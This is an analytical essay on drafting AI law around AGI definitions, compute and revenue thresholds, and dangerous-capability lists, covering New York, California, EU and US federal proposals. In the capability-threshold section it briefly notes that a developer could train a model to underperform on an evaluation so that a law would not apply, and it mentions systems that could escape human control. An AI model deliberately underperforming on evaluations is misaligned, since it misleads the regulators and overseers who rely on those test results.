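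The bill passed by New York's legislature covered distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can acquire much of the stronger one's ability with far less computing power, so a threshold based only on computing power would miss it. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill in return for amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test. It takes effect in January 2027.

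Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined superintelligence in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. Under their definition, the system must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

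"Match or exceed" is a low bar for superintelligence, because a system that only equalled people in most domains would qualify if it met the other conditions. Many definitions would class such a system as AGI. Evaluators would also have trouble deciding whether a system can "potentially" do something that "could plausibly" escape control. The bill's main duty avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on the definition. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

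The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, sets a much higher threshold, defining superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing them until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. Its definition is clear enough for a petition, but a ban on development has to apply before the system exists, and nobody can test whether an unfinished system would outperform all humans. A statute would therefore have to prohibit something developers can recognise earlier, such as very large training runs.

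The White House Accord has the opposite problem, because its commitments hardly depend on the subject its title suggests. Trump and six technology companies signed it in September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments apply to the companies that signed, whether or not anyone has decided that a system is superintelligent. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

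### Drafting around a capability

A legislator could still write a rule for any system that meets a definition of AGI. Such a rule would directly address what many people worry about, and it wouldn't go out of date when developers found cheaper ways to build such a system. But developers often wouldn't know before training a model whether the rule would cover it, because they often can't predict what the model will be able to do.

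The rule would also have to specify a test in detail. Suppose it covered any system that scored at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra passed that mark with only one of its two harnesses, so the choice of harness would determine whether the law applied. If the rule imposed burdensome duties, a developer would have a reason to choose the harness with the lower score, or to train the model to do badly. Under a contract like Microsoft's, where a declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations, the developer would instead have a reason to seek a high score.

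### Drafting around compute

Training compute is much easier to count. Developers plan it in advance, pay for it and keep records of it. A common estimate is that a language model's main training run takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold.

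Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve closer attention, but not as the only basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take. This is sensible because a model trained with less compute can be more capable. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5, the stronger model, with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that training a model to reason before answering could improve it a great deal at relatively low cost, so it could get better results from a smaller initial training run than the one it had used for GPT-4.5.

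A made-up pair of models shows how this could mislead a regulator:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 300 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Main training run | 1.2 × 10^26 operations | 5.4 × 10^25 operations |
| Training to reason | None | 2 × 10^25 operations |
| Total | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| Above the EU's line | Yes | Yes |
| Above California's line | Yes | No |

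If training in reasoning made B the better model, California's threshold would cover only the weaker one. A lower threshold, like the EU's, would cover both, but it would also include models of little concern. Laws can reduce this problem by placing duties on companies as well as models. Under California's law, a developer that had trained A would still need to publish a safety framework, but it could release B without publishing the report required for each new frontier model.

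Compute thresholds also become less effective over time. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would then miss new models with that capability. The EU and California anticipated this. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

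A training-compute threshold doesn't count what a model gains after training from a better harness or more time to think. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from the same trained model. A revenue threshold keeps small firms and universities out of an expensive compliance system, but a company that hasn't sold anything can still build a dangerous model.

### Drafting around dangerous abilities

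A rule can instead list the capabilities people fear, as *Superintelligence Strategy* does with sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. Such a list makes the rule's purpose clear and covers dangerous narrow systems as well as general ones.

OpenAI's release of Astra shows that the two kinds of label can have different effects. Besides Brockman's claim about AGI, The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The AGI claim did not change what customers could do with the model, but the cybersecurity classification came with restrictions, and both released versions blocked access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

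However, lists can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Testers also need expert knowledge, and sometimes secret information, to judge whether a model could really help someone make a weapon. The developer usually has the best access to the model, so it often tests its own product. Test results normally come late in development, so a list alone gives regulators little warning.

California's combination of methods is more practical than any one of them alone. California uses compute to decide which models to examine, revenue to decide which companies can bear the heavier duties, and a list of catastrophic risks to specify what those companies should look for. Adding a definition of AGI would create new legal disputes without making dangerous models easier to find. A power like the Commission's to designate models below the compute threshold would help with cases like model B.

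### Whether AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that no AI system will cause sudden economic or political effects by crossing a capability threshold. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and which changed military power almost at once. AI's effects depend on businesses developing useful products, workers learning to use them and organisations changing how they operate, all of which can take decades.

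If AGI is defined by a system's effects on the economy, people can confirm that it has arrived only long afterwards, much as historians identified the Industrial Revolution. People might be able to check a definition based on the system's abilities on the day of release, but the result would have few practical implications. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a declaration of AGI is not actionable, since it wouldn't help a business decide what to buy or a government decide what rule to pass.

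The events of September 2026 fit the second half of this dilemma fairly well. After Brockman's announcement, a company still had to find out whether Astra could do its accounts reliably and at what price, just as it would have if he had said nothing.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption applies best to ordinary economic effects. If a system can break into computers or help to design a pathogen, a single attacker can do harm with it before employers have reorganised their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have the same tools, and that governments should strengthen defences such as software security and controls on the materials for making weapons. These measures are worth having under almost any forecast, but attackers may learn to use a new model before the measures are in place.

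Many people who want early rules accept that there might be no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, and see this as a reason not to wait for one. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues call for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches specified capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Legislators would decide the response in advance instead of during an emergency. The milestones are particular abilities, so the proposal doesn't require anyone to identify when AI becomes AGI.

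Others think even this would be too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. A limit that low would rule out training many existing models. The institute accepts this because nobody knows how close to superintelligence developers can safely go, and a rule that takes effect after they have built it might be useless.

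Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against rules that take effect only when AGI arrives, but much weaker against rules that apply earlier, since these don't depend on AGI being a milestone. Whether to adopt a limit as strict as the institute's depends mainly on how likely one thinks AI systems are to suddenly become uncontrollable, and defining AGI can't settle that question.

### Who benefits from a vague term

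Critics also suspect that companies keep the definition of AGI vague because the vagueness is useful to them. The Decoder argues that AGI has turned from a scientific milestone into a bargaining chip, and notes that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, didn't share a definition or timeline even when they discussed their panel on a podcast. Siegler calls AGI a marketing term and sees no downside for OpenAI in using it as one.

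Altman's statements give the critics some evidence. In August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term", though OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still depended on the term. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said they wanted to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they planned to "define what that means" when the time came. An automated researcher is a more specific goal than AGI, but a company that defines it only at the deadline can choose a definition its latest system meets.

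The timing of Brockman's announcement also fits the suspicion. Under the October 2025 terms, independent experts would have reviewed a formal declaration and could have rejected it in public. That process had apparently ended by September 2026, so he could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without anyone having to verify it. But Astra was much better than earlier models, so he may simply have found the claim more believable.

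Other evidence counts against the simplest form of the charge. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI while the clause was in force, because a verified declaration would have ended its revenue-share payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights, but it didn't declare it. The clause's vagueness was also a problem for the companies. Microsoft feared an early declaration, and according to the Daily Star, both sides chafed at the agreement.

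The better evidence is how differently the companies acted in private and in public. When large payments depended on AGI, they adopted a profit figure, then a panel and finally fixed dates. OpenAI's public definition stayed the same throughout, and Brockman made his September announcement without naming a test. This shows that OpenAI could be more precise when it had a reason to be, though it doesn't prove that the company set out to mislead anyone.
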